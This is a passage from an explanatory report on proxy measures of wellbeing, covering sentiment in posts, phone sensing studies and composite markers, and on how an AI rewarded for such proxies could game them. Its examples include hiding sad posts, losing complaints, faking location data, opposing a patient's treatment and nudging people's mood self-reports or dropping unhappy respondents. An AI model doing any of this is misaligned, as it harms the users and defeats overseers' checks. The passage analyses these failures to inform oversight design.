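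Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used the weather instead of an experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also that of posts by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. This supports the idea that emotional expression spreads, but the posts still may not reflect what people feel.

The experiment caused a public outcry because Facebook had treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

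An optimizer rewarded for positive posts could increase its reward by hiding sad ones, whether or not emotions are contagious. The effect on each user would be tiny, but hiding a post is easy, and the AI could do it to everyone at once. Ana might then not learn that a friend's father had died, and the friend would wonder why she never wrote.

### Suggested replies, emoji and missing complaints

A system that controls how people write can change sentiment far more than a news feed can. Many phones and email programs suggest words or whole replies. In a 2018 experiment by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, people wrote restaurant reviews on a keyboard that suggested phrases. Their reviews were more positive when the suggestions were more positive, even though the restaurants were the same.

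Suggestions can also do some good. Hohenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that people wrote more positively in chats when they could use suggested replies, and that their partners found them more cooperative. If Ana is tired and a suggested "Thanks, that's really helpful" keeps her from snapping at a colleague, both of them may have a better afternoon. But an AI rewarded for positive wording would offer her the same phrase even when the colleague hadn't helped.

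Emoji and punctuation are even easier to manipulate. VADER, the sentiment tool that Li and colleagues used, gives a positive sentence a higher score if it ends in exclamation marks. A keyboard that changed "Thanks." to "Thanks!!!" would therefore make its users seem happier. So would one that added a smiling face to every message, including Ana's condolences.

Employers can get a similar effect without any software if they make cheerfulness part of the job. Once people know that a manager sees the average sentiment of the team chat, they will say there that they are excited about the new schedule and complain about it elsewhere. This is emotional labor in writing, and it also means the manager no longer hears what's wrong.

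An AI could also keep complaints from being counted. It might bury the complaint form five menus deep, or end a chat as soon as the customer said thank you. If 100 customers each send a message and 30 are angry, a filter that loses 20 of the angry messages reduces the angry share from 30 percent to 12.5 percent (10 of the remaining 80), even though all 30 customers are still angry and 20 of them are now waiting for a reply.

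Text can become more cheerful even when nobody is trying to manipulate its sentiment. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) reports a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people with intense emotions. Users' writing became more positive with this chatbot than with a general one, but the difference in the moods they reported was not statistically significant. Users rated their mood by picking an emoji, a crude measure that may have missed a real benefit. A developer who looked only at the text would have concluded that the chatbot improved users' moods, which the trial did not establish.

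### Whether writing can improve mood

Putting feelings into words can change those feelings, so an AI that influences what people write might help them. Psychologists have tested two kinds of writing that would get opposite sentiment scores.

In gratitude exercises, people regularly list things they are thankful for or write a letter of thanks. A 2016 meta-analysis by Davis and colleagues found that these exercises raised psychological wellbeing by 0.17 standard deviations compared with neutral activities. An effect of that size would leave the average participant better off than about 57 percent of the comparison group. Gratitude had no advantage over other exercises meant to improve wellbeing (−0.03). Still, the small benefit is worth a few minutes of writing, and the sentiment score rises along with the person's mood. A list of three good things may remind someone of a pleasant lunch,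 but if an AI keeps asking for more, the person will end up listing things they barely care about, and the score will still rise.

Expressive writing asks people to write about the most upsetting experiences of their lives, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days. The psychologist James Pennebaker developed the method in the 1980s and later helped create LIWC, partly to analyze the essays. Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 experiments found an average benefit across health and psychological outcomes of r = 0.075, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is similar to the benefit of gratitude exercises. People often feel worse right after a writing session.

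The essays are also full of negative words. If Ana spent four evenings writing about her mother's illness, her sentiment score would fall each evening, and any improvement in her mood might come only weeks later. An app rewarded for raising the score would interrupt her on the first evening and suggest she list things she was grateful for.

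## Smartphone traces of mood

Phones also record behavior that their owners never put into words. A man who has stopped answering messages leaves no text to score, but his phone may show that he stayed home all weekend, walked 400 steps and unlocked the screen 90 times. Depression often makes people withdraw and slow down, so researchers hoped that such traces would reveal low mood without anyone having to ask. These traces would be unusually easy for an optimizer to change, because an app can suggest an errand or lock the screen.

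### Turning raw data into features

A phone's raw data are mostly long lists of times and coordinates, which software condenses into numbers called features. Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, set out a method for location that many later studies adopted. Their app recorded a phone's coordinates every five minutes. Software set aside the readings taken while the person was moving faster than 1 kilometer an hour and grouped the rest into places with a radius of up to 500 meters. It treated the place where the person spent most of the time between midnight and 6 a.m. as home. From these places it calculated several features:

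- Location variance: how widely a person's stopping points are spread over the map. It is the logarithm of the variance in latitude plus the variance in longitude.
- Home stay: the percentage of time the person spends at home.
- Circadian movement: how closely the person's movements repeat every 24 hours.
- Entropy: how evenly the person divides their time among places.

The formula for entropy is

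H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of time spent at one place. If Ben spends half his day at home and half at his office, his entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or about 0.69. If Chloe stays home all day, her only share is 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, her entropy is 0. Ana spends 16 hours at home and 8 at the reception desk, which gives her 0.64. An AI that could move her only between those two places would get the highest entropy by keeping her at work for 12 hours.

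Saeb and colleagues also used normalized entropy, which divides H by the logarithm of the number of places. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't automatically rise when someone visits more places. Suppose Ana spends an hour at a supermarket instead of at home. Her entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.79, but her normalized entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.72, because she divides her time less evenly among three places than she did between two. An AI rewarded for entropy would tell her to go, and one rewarded for normalized entropy would tell her to stay home, though neither measure shows whether she likes shopping.

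Other features are simpler to compute. The phone counts steps from rhythmic jolts in its motion sensor data. It logs each time the screen turns on or unlocks, the number and length of calls, and the number of messages. Some keyboards record typing dynamics, such as typing speed, pauses between keys and use of the delete key, without storing the words. An app can also estimate when someone slept by looking for a long stretch at night when the phone was still and the screen was off. If Ana leaves her phone in the kitchen at nine and reads in bed until one, the app may overestimate her sleep by four hours.

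### Location and depression

Saeb and colleagues recruited 40 adults through Craigslist, gave them a depression questionnaire and tracked their phones for two weeks. People with more symptoms had less regular daily movements (a correlation of −0.63), lower location variance (−0.58) and lower normalized entropy (−0.58), meaning they spread their time less evenly across places. They also used their phones for longer (0.54). Using normalized entropy alone, software distinguished people with at least mild symptoms from people without them with 86.5 percent accuracy.

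Technical problems and uncharged phones left only 18 people with enough location data to analyze. With so few people, a correlation of −0.58 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to −0.82. Each participant also filled in the questionnaire only once, so all the correlations compare different people rather than the same person over time.

The finding held in a first replication. In *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016) followed 48 college students for ten weeks and found that location variance, entropy and circadian movement correlated with symptom severity at −0.43 to −0.46.

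A much larger sample gave weaker results. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to 57 students on one campus and to 5,262 people across the United States, all of whom used the same mood-tracking app. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.82 for the students but only 0.57 for the national sample. Software that used people's demographic details instead of their movements did slightly better, at 0.59.

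The students' similarity to one another probably doesn't explain the 0.82. Two kilometers may be a short outing for a student in a city and a long one for a 78-year-old in the country, so Müller and colleagues tested whether movement is more informative among people who live alike. They trained separate models for groups of similar age, sex, education or surroundings, and the average AUC fell to 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help either, nor did keeping only those with the most location data. Chance in a sample of 57 is a more likely explanation, or some habit peculiar to that campus. One of the most useful clues in the student data was that the phones of depressed students had produced fewer location records.

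*The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants. The correlation with depression was −0.25 for distance traveled, −0.17 for location variance, −0.13 for entropy and 0.10 for time at home. Even these weak correlations may overestimate the strength of the relationship, because most of the studies were small and small studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished. Only three studies reported within-person correlations, and they differed too much to combine. *Passive Smartphone Sensing of Adolescents' Mental Health*, a meta-analysis of 45 samples of people aged 12 to 24, found an overall correlation of 0.12 between phone data and mental health.

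The direction of an association can also change. In a four-week study of adolescents, *Impact of Digital Phenotypes and Question-Asking on Emotional Disorders in Adolescents* (2025), higher location variance went with slightly more depression (0.10), and more phone use went with slightly less (−0.11). Saeb and colleagues had found the reverse for both. An older review, *Correlations Between Objective Behavioral Features Collected From Mobile and Wearable Devices*, had listed screen time among the features most consistently linked to depression. But the adults Saeb and colleagues tracked in 2013 used their phones for an average of 41 minutes a day. A teenager who sees friends mainly through a phone may be lonely on a day of little use. An optimizer trained on the adults' data would therefore try to improve the teenager's mood by taking the phone away.

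### Predicting mood from moment to moment

Depression lasts for weeks, but an optimizer planning Ana's afternoon needs an estimate of her mood that afternoon. Four studies published in 2026 tested whether software can infer momentary mood from phone data, which most of them combined with data from a watch. Their results depend on whether the software already had data from the person.

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected 53,139 mood reports from 282 Korean students over three yearly rounds of about four weeks each. It tested software on later days from the same students, on students left out of the training data, and on students from a different year. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trained software on 195 Americans with depression and tested it on 50 others. *Comparing personalized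 and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) followed 242 patients in Berlin who were about to start therapy, most often for depression or anxiety. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) used only phones and tested its software on roughly the last day of a two-week study of 133 adults.

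| Study | What the software predicted | People it knew | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pleasant or unpleasant mood (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.58, or 0.54 in a different year |
| Akre-Bhide and colleagues | Feeling at all happy (AUC) | not tested | 0.51 |
| Akre-Bhide and colleagues | Feeling at all sad (AUC) | not tested | 0.57 |
| Hammelrath and colleagues | Negative feeling (variation explained) | 52.0% | about 0% |
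| Zhu and colleagues | Negative feeling (variation explained) | 45.2% | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Positive feeling (variation explained) | 32.5% | not tested |

For new people, the software is close to guessing, and for happiness its results can't be distinguished from guessing. Even the 0.58 may overstate how well it detects mood. When Zhang and colleagues tested new students, they counted a mood as "pleasant" if it was above the middle of the whole group, so the software could raise its score by telling cheerful students from gloomy ones, without detecting changes in any student's mood.

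The percentages are much better for people whose data the software already had, almost entirely because it can use each person's average. Hammelrath and colleagues compared their best model with a rule that uses no sensors and always predicts that a patient will feel as bad as usual. The rule explained 51.2 percent of the variation and the model 52.0 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sensors reduced the typical error from 0.600 to 0.596 points.

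Zhu and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain. Their best model, which combined phone data with each person's past ratings, explained 45.2 percent of the variation in negative feeling, compared with 40.2 percent for the person's average alone. For positive feeling, it did no better than the average, which explained 36.1 percent.

These averages can help a clinic identify its worst-off patients, but they are worthless as a target for an AI. If an app estimates Ana's mood as her usual mood plus a tiny correction based on her phone data, an AI that changes her day can change only the correction.

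Zhu and colleagues also compared individual features with mood within each person, and none had a standardized association as large as 0.06. People felt slightly better than usual when they divided their time among more places and slightly worse when they spent more of it at work. In the bell-curve model from earlier, an AI could raise wellbeing by only about 0.19 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.06.

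Phones may do better at detecting extremes. When Akre-Bhide and colleagues included only moments in which people felt either not at all sad or extremely sad, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.71. Hammelrath and colleagues suggest that less summarized data could also help, since most of these models use totals over an hour or more. A more detailed record might distinguish a walk in the park from a search for a lost wallet, even if both come to 2,000 steps.

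### Errands, calls and locked screens

The easiest way to raise most location features is to send people somewhere. An app could route Ana home past a pharmacy on the far side of town, tell her that a parcel is waiting at a distant depot, or recommend a gym an hour away over the one next door. Location variance is the logarithm of a quantity that grows with the square of distance, so a dull afternoon in another city can raise it more than a month of visits to friends nearby. Visits to a friend 300 meters away might not count at all, because the method of Saeb and colleagues would probably merge the friend's flat with Ana's home.

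An AI could arrange calls just as easily. A reminder for Ana to phone her mother may please both of them, but a call with a dentist's receptionist or a salesman adds just as much to the call log. It is also unclear whether an optimizer would try to increase or reduce calls. In Zhu and colleagues' data, people felt slightly more negative after an hour with more calls than usual, perhaps because trouble at work or in the family leads to calls. A system that learned this pattern might block Ana's calls on the day her mother went into the hospital, which would keep Ana from finding out and do nothing for her mother's illness.

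If the target is less screen time, the AI can lock the screen. Locking Ana's phone at nine every evening would also lengthen the sleep that the phone infers, even if she was watching television or lying awake worrying. Some people do sleep better without a phone in bed, so the lock might happen to help her. Typing measures can also improve when her mood hasn't. She will type faster and use the delete key less if her keyboard completes more of her words, or if she gets off a crowded bus.

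All of these features depend on the phone going where its owner goes. If Ana's teenage son borrows her phone for a day out on Saturday, she will seem to have had an active, sociable day. People who earn rewards for steps have tied their phones to dogs, and shops sell cradles that rock a phone to add steps overnight. Android phones also have a developer setting that lets an app supply false coordinates, so an AI with enough access could falsify Ana's location data without involving her.

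An optimizer could also exploit the way an app handles gaps in its data, without falsifying any of it. Hammelrath and colleagues' app recorded a location only when the phone detected a change, so where data were missing and the patient hadn't reported traveling, the researchers assumed two hours at home. That was reasonable, but it applied to about a fifth of their records, and a phone forgotten on a desk would have looked the same as a patient staying home. Suppose Ana spends 16 of 24 hours at home, or 67 percent of the day. If the app checks her location half as often while she is there, to save battery, and then calculates her home stay by counting readings, the result drops to 50 percent.

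### Akathisia, mania and an evening at home

Drugs can make people move more while making them miserable. Antipsychotics and some anti-nausea drugs, such as metoclopramide, can cause akathisia, a restlessness in which patients feel driven to move. They pace, rock and shift from foot to foot, and can find it agonizing to sit through a meal. Some describe akathisia as the worst feeling of their lives, and doctors take it seriously partly because it can contribute to suicidal thoughts.

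A patient whose new drug causes akathisia, a restless urge to move, may pace the hall for three hours with a phone in his pocket and take more than 10,000 steps. A system that took steps as a sign of good mood would interpret this as evidence that the drug was working well. Doctors treat akathisia by lowering the dose, changing the drug or adding another, often propranolol. Each of these would reduce the step count if it worked, so the AI would have a reason to oppose the treatment. Location entropy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the whole hall lies within one 500-meter place.

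Mania, the elevated phase of bipolar disorder, raises almost every trace that depression lowers. People in a manic episode may sleep three hours a night, call old acquaintances at two in the morning and drive to another city on a whim. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026), a review, describes a study in which patients visited fewer places during depression and moved more, and more randomly, during mania. According to the review, departures from a patient's usual movements, combined with other data, could signal a relapse up to 72 hours ahead. A psychiatrist using phone data this way worries about a change in either direction. An AI that maximizes activity would score a change toward mania as an improvement and lithium, which prevents manic episodes, as harmful.

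Mania is a harder case than akathisia because it can feel wonderful. If all that matters is how someone feels right now, the high reading may sometimes be correct. But many manic episodes are irritable or frightened instead of euphoric, and some combine frantic energy with despair. Depression often follows, sometimes along with debts and a broken marriage. An AI that maximized Ana's experienced wellbeing over the whole year would try to prevent the episode, while one that maximized a mood score based on this week's calls and travel would not.

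A system can also make the opposite mistake with a healthy person. After five days of smiling at strangers, Ana puts her phone in a drawer on Friday evening, makes soup and reads a novel under a blanket. Her phone records no steps, no calls, an entropy of 0 and a home stay of 100 percent. It would have recorded the same if she had spent the evening crying. A system that acts on these features will interrupt either evening, and it will rate her higher if she gives in and goes to a party she dreads.

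### Behavioral activation

Getting people to do more is also an established treatment for depression, called behavioral activation. It is based on the idea that low mood leads people to avoid things that might lift it. The patient keeps a diary of activities and feelings, and she and her therapist look for what helps. They then schedule activities she enjoys or cares about, starting with small ones, and she does them whether or not she feels like it. If this works, an AI that nudges people out of the house might do a lot of good even though it relies on a poor marker of mood.

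Behavioral activation does work. In 1996, Jacobson and colleagues compared full cognitive therapy with its activity component in 150 depressed patients and found that the activity component worked as well on its own. Dimidjian and colleagues (2006) found that among more severely depressed patients, behavioral activation was about as effective as an antidepressant and better than cognitive therapy. In a British trial of 440 adults by Richards and colleagues (2016), junior mental health workers delivered behavioral activation, while better-trained therapists delivered cognitive behavioral therapy. A year later, both groups averaged 8.4 on a depression scale from 0 to 27. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Ekers and colleagues estimated the benefit over control conditions at 0.74 standard deviations, although many of the trials were small and of low quality.

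Phone traces might even detect improvement. The review *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which early changes in time at home predicted whether patients' symptoms would improve. Going out more may have caused the patients' recovery or resulted from it.

Whether an optimizer could get the same benefit depends on which part of the treatment helps. If any movement is enough, errands and detours should work nearly as well as therapy. Exercise trials give this view some support. A large 2024 meta-analysis by Noetel and colleagues found that walking or jogging reduced depression by 0.62 standard deviations compared with control conditions, though the reviewers had low confidence in the figure. *Positive effects of brief body exercises on mood* (2026) reports a benefit even from short exercises in daily life.

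Phones mostly record ordinary movement, which differs from exercise programs. Rehder, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *An individual participant data meta-analysis*, pooled 67 datasets in which 8,223 people wore motion sensors and rated their feelings during everyday life. When people had moved more than usual, they felt slightly better afterward, with an overall within-person correlation of 0.05. The results varied widely between feelings. Compared with sitting, walking was associated with 0.62 points more energy on a scale from 1 to 4, but only 0.16 points more pleasantness and 0.22 points less calmness. Sadness, anxiety and anger showed no reliable change, although a depressed person often wants relief from these feelings most. People also moved more after they had felt good, so good moods may have led to some of the walking.

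Luo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *GPS-Derived Daily Mobility and Daily Well-Being in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 109 Swiss people aged 65 to 89. On days when they visited more places and ranged more widely, they were more satisfied with their lives, but they reported neither more positive feelings nor fewer negative ones. An outing may give someone the sense of a day well spent without improving how they feel during it. If so, an AI that aimed to improve people's feelings would be wrong to target mobility, though many people might still be grateful for the outings.

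What people do at a destination probably matters more than how far they travel. *GPS-Based Approaches to Assessing Psychosocial Health in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2026) describes a study of older park visitors in which active visitors who lingered felt more relaxed afterward than those who walked. A mood score based on step counts would have ranked the walkers higher. The visitors chose how to spend their time, so the study can't show that lingering relaxed them, but the result fits the way therapists choose activities. Therapists try to suit the activity to the patient rather than maximize movement. For a lonely patient the right activity may be a phone call, and for one who keeps busy to avoid grieving, it may be an afternoon at home with old photographs.

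Few trials have directly tested whether patients get better because they do more, so it remains uncertain which part of the treatment works. The treatment also involves a sympathetic person, a plan and the relief of having kept a promise to oneself. An app could supply some of this. Hammelrath and colleagues envisage one that suggests an activity whenever sensors detect a bad mood. Their results imply that the timing would be little better than random, but an unneeded suggestion to call a friend does little harm, and people can ignore it.

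A therapist and an optimizer respond differently after the activity. Suppose Ana's therapist suggests Thursday lunch with her sister, and they spend it arguing about their mother's care. The therapist will ask about it the following week and help her plan something else. An AI rewarded for location entropy or distance traveled would record the lunch as a success and, if the restaurant was far enough away, schedule it again.

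## Whether combining markers solves the problem

When Ana argued with her sister over lunch, her phone counted the lunch as a success, but a watch might have detected her racing heart, and a camera might have recorded her scowl. Designers could therefore reward an optimizer for a composite score that averages several markers.

Combining markers that have different errors should measure mood more accurately, because the errors partly cancel, as lucky guesses and careless slips do over a long exam. A composite should also be harder to game. A reminder to smile raises the smile score without changing markers such as cortisol, so it raises an average of five markers by only a fifth as much.

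### Five markers in numbers

Suppose that five markers each have a correlation of 0.2 with experienced wellbeing, W, and that a different outside cause disturbs each one. In the earlier model, one such marker is

M = 0.2W + 0.98U

When an analyst averages all five, the wellbeing part stays at 0.2W, because it is the same in every marker. The outside causes are independent, so some push the average up while others push it down. The variance of an average of five independent quantities is one-fifth of the variance of one, so the outside causes contribute 0.96 / 5, or 0.192, to the variance of the composite. Wellbeing contributes 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation between the composite and wellbeing is therefore

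0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.192) ≈ 0.415

An AI that picked the plan with the best combined reading out of 1,000 would raise Ana's wellbeing by about 1.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 if it used one marker.

The result changes once the AI can act on the outside causes. Suppose it has one unit of effort, and raising wellbeing by w and an outside cause by u takes w² + u², so large changes take disproportionately more effort than small ones. The AI gets the highest score by raising each in proportion to how much one unit of it adds to the score. For a single marker, the ratio of wellbeing to outside cause is 0.2 to 0.98, so Ana's wellbeing rises by 0.2 units.

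A unit of any one outside cause adds only 0.98 / 5, or 0.196, to the composite, about as much as a unit of wellbeing. The AI therefore changes wellbeing and the five outside causes by about the same amount. Wellbeing rises by 0.415 units, so the composite has so far worked as its supporters hope.

Suppose a single outside cause moves all five markers together, with no more effort than moving one took. Raising every marker by 0.98 raises their average by 0.98. The AI faces the same choice between 0.2 and 0.98 as it did with one marker, and wellbeing again rises by only 0.2 units.

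| Outside causes the AI can change | Gain in wellbeing with one marker | Gain with the composite |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each marker | 0.20 | 0.415 |
| One that moves all five | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both kinds | 0.14 | 0.18 |

If the shared cause never varied in the designers' data, the composite's correlation with wellbeing would still be 0.415.

Separate outside causes can reduce the gain from the composite as much as a shared one. If each of the five markers has its own cause, and changing that cause takes only a fifth as much effort as an equal change in wellbeing, the gain also drops to 0.2.

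Real markers also differ widely in how well they track mood. The reported correlations with mood are roughly 0.3 for facial expressions, 0.3 for text, 0.06 for the best phone features, 0.03 for a watch's stress score and, at the most favorable end of the estimate, 0.02 for hair cortisol (ignoring the sign). These figures come from very different studies, so any calculation based on them is rough. If the errors were independent, a plain average of the five markers would have a correlation of 0.31 with mood, hardly better than facial expressions alone. The best possible weighting would reach 0.41, but 86 percent of the weight would be on facial expressions and text, so an AI could raise most of the score by reminding people to smile and adding exclamation marks to what they type.

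Assuming independent errors is also generous. If the errors of the five equal markers had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the composite would reach 0.29 instead of 0.415, and adding more markers could never raise it above 0.35. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes a theory in which bodily responses belong to a fast, automatic system, while feelings and behavior belong to a slower, reflective one. Measures would agree within each system but only weakly, if at all, between them, so a third bodily sensor might mostly repeat what the first two had recorded.

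### How far feelings, faces and bodies agree

Psychologists call agreement between what people feel, what they show and what their bodies do during an emotion "response coherence". Some believe that an emotion is a central mechanism that sets off all three, which would make averaging markers a sensible way to detect it. Others believe that the responses arise separately and that people recognize certain combinations as emotions. If so, there is much less reason to expect the markers to agree.

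Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds?*, called the evidence for coherence surprisingly limited, although smiles closely tracked amusement in their own experiment. Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, reviewed nine studies in which people turned a dial to rate their feelings second by second while researchers recorded their faces, their bodies or both. In the five American studies that compared feeling with visible behavior, the average correlation was 0.49. In the seven that compared feeling with bodily responses, it was 0.28.

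Those averages are probably too high for an optimizer's purposes. Researchers usually shifted one recording by up to ten seconds relative to the other and kept the best match, and the reviewers then ignored whether each correlation was positive or negative. An optimizer needs the sign to determine whether to raise or lower a marker. In a Japanese study of 56 adults included in the review, the correlation between felt arousal and skin conductance (a measure of sweating), ignoring the sign, averaged 0.62 during a film that provoked anger and 0.60 during one meant to be neutral. With the sign, the averages were −0.07 and 0.14.

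Agreement also depends on what people are doing. In a study of 160 American women watching funny and sad film scenes, the women's feelings correlated at 0.49 with how positive they looked to trained coders and at 0.41 with skin conductance. While they gave a stressful speech, the correlations were 0.17 and −0.01. HRV had almost no relation to feeling in either situation. Developers who tuned a composite on people watching television would therefore get much worse readings at Ana's reception desk. Her job may weaken the readings further, since Mauss and colleagues also describe experiments in which feelings and other responses agreed less when people were told to suppress their reactions.

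Age can also weaken the link between feelings and bodily signs. Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026) write in *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* that older adults watching films can feel as aroused as younger adults, or more so, while their bodies respond less. Sato and Saito (2024) discuss a similar gap between feelings and faces in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*. A composite tuned on students might score a delighted older person as bored. But one study that Laulan and colleagues cite found closer agreement in older adults than in younger ones during sadness.

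A composite could look for a pattern instead of taking an average, since happiness might produce a distinct combination of changes in heart rate, blood pressure and sweating even if no single measure identifies it. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies. Emotions did change the body, but the changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and results for the same emotion varied widely. The team also trained software to identify the emotion from the bodily data. It was fairly good at recognizing anger but labeled other emotions as anger nearly as often.

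Siegel and colleagues' results don't rule out a useful composite of bodily measures. Most of the studies they analyzed had recorded fewer than half of the measures, so the analysis relied partly on estimated values. They also left out facial muscles and didn't test whether bodily measures can separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. That distinction matters much more for an AI that maximizes happiness than the one between anger and fear.

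The evidence that bodily markers track pleasantness is mixed. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that heart rate and facial activity tend to follow valence, while skin conductance and pupil size follow arousal. But Mauss and colleagues' review describes a study of 215 American adolescents in which feeling more anxious during certain films was associated with a faster heart rate, and feeling more depressed with a slower one. A composite that rewards a slow heart rate would therefore count greater anxiety as bad and greater depression as good. *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life* followed 25 adults for four weeks and found that heart rate and skin conductance rose when people felt more awake and active, which is a measure of arousal, not valence.

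### Sedatives, stimulants and a cheerful check-in

Sedation is one outside cause that could move several markers at once, since a drowsy person rarely shows distress. The table shows which way sedation and some alternatives would probably move each marker. "Better" means the direction that earns reward, whether or not the person feels better.

| | Cortisol | HRV | Smiles | Speech and text | Steps and outings |
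|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepine, at a sedating dose | Better | Usually worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Amphetamine | Worse | Worse | Often better | Often better | Better |
| Lively party | Often worse | Worse | Better | Better | Better |
| Guided evening check-in | Better | Better | Better | Better | No change |

Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam and lorazepam, usually lower cortisol, but they tend to reduce the vagus nerve's influence on the heart, which lowers heart rate variability (HRV). At a sedating dose they also relax the face, slow speech and make people move less. A mood score that averages these five markers would probably fall, so it would give an AI little reason to sedate anyone. Other sedatives affect these markers differently. Clonidine, for example, slows the heart and can raise HRV, but people who take enough of it to become drowsy still won't smile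 or walk more.

Sedation is a much greater danger when a composite consists of signs of distress, such as frowns, raised voices, complaints, cortisol and phone use at night. All of these can fall when someone is half asleep. An institution that wants quiet residents could easily choose such signs, and regulators have criticized nursing homes for giving sedating drugs to agitated people. Adding signs of energy would help, though a composite of those alone would favor stimulants. Signs of distress would count against a stimulant such as amphetamine, which raises cortisol, speeds up the heart and keeps people awake. Combining the two kinds of sign therefore protects fairly well against both sedatives and stimulants.

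Combining markers protects less well against an app that controls when and how it takes its readings. Suppose that at nine every evening, Ana's phone asks her to sit down, breathe slowly, smile at the camera and name three good things about her day. Her cortisol is already low at that hour, the breathing raises her HRV, and the instructions make her expression and words more cheerful. If the app has also sent her across town to collect a parcel, her movement data improve too. All five markers now look better, and this took Ana less effort than making a new friend would. Designers could prevent this particular trick by recording the markers at random times that the AI can't choose or know in advance.

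Ana may have a wonderful evening at the party even though excitement lowers her HRV and giving a toast raises her cortisol. Since disagreement between markers can be a sign of cheating, designers might want to reward the AI only when every marker improves. This rule makes no difference in the five-marker model, where the gain in wellbeing is still 0.415 with separate causes and 0.2 with a shared one. It does help if one marker is very hard to fake, because the AI can no longer ignore that marker and work on the easy ones. But the AI would get no reward for the party, and it would be rewarded for the check-in as long as there was a parcel to collect.

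### Randomizing the intervention

Finding out whether a higher composite score means a better life requires a randomized experiment that also asks people how they feel. Suppose a company wants to check three things that its AI has started doing. For each one, it recruits 400 users and randomly assigns half to receive the intervention, while the other half carry on as before. It records everyone's composite score for several weeks. Meanwhile, a separate team sends everyone short experience-sampling prompts, and the AI has no access to the answers.

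The answers have to be new, because any ratings the company used to train the composite come from before the AI started changing the markers.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in everything except the intervention, so any difference in their average composite scores or average ratings of feeling is the intervention's effect on that measure. If the two effects differ, something other than feeling has changed the composite score. These results are invented, and the effects are in standard deviations.

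| What the AI does | Effect on the composite | Effect on reported feeling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frees one afternoon a week for seeing friends | +0.15 | +0.35 | True improvement |
| Runs the evening check-in | +0.80 | +0.02 | Flat |
| Reminds people to smile at work | +0.60 | −0.30 | Harmful |

An AI that followed the composite would choose the check-in first, the smile reminders second and the free afternoon last. The free afternoon ranks last because each unit of wellbeing raises the composite by only 0.415 units, so a real gain of 0.35 raises it by about 0.15. A very large rise in the composite should make the company suspicious, since wellbeing alone could produce a rise of 0.80 only if people felt almost two standard deviations better. Morphine lowered cortisol in the experiment described earlier but left women angrier, and a drug like it could produce a result like the one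 in the last row.

With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so the check-in might make people slightly happier or slightly less happy. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in total. The average could also be near zero because the check-in cheers up some users and irritates others. N-of-1 trials like those described earlier could detect this.

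An AI that invents many interventions will also produce some that appear to work only by chance. If the company tested 1,000 that did nothing, about 25 would appear to make people significantly happier. Repeating the test on new people would eliminate nearly all of them. The prompts also have to continue long enough to catch delayed harm, such as the consequences of avoiding a job interview.

### Keeping the reports out of the AI's reach

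The check works only if the AI's sole way to influence the reports is to change how people feel. If it controls when people are prompted for a rating, it can ask just after a funny video. If it talks to users, it can tell them how well they seem to be doing and hint that a low rating would be ungrateful. Ana may also work out for herself that a rating of 30 brings another breathing exercise, and start answering 80 to avoid the exercises.

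An AI can also affect who answers. Suppose 150 of the 200 people who receive an intervention would rate their mood at 60 and the other 50 would rate it at 20, for an average of 50. If 30 of the unhappy people find the app so annoying that they stop responding, the average among the rest rises to about 55, although nobody feels better. The separate team should therefore compare response rates between the groups and try to reach the people who stopped responding.

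A more gradual failure begins if the company trains the next version of the AI on whatever raised people's ratings of their own mood. The ratings then become part of the target, even if the AI never sees them, and the AI may learn to change how people answer instead of how they feel. Randomization can't detect this, because the effect on the ratings is real. Detecting it would take other evidence, such as long interviews or the impressions of close friends, and a capable AI might learn to influence those too.

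The company could instead use the check only to reject harmful interventions and keep the results out of training. This is safer, but it still applies some selection. If engineers repeatedly discard the versions of the AI that fail the check and modify those that pass, they may eventually end up with a version that is very good at passing.

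## What AI systems trained on signs of emotion have done

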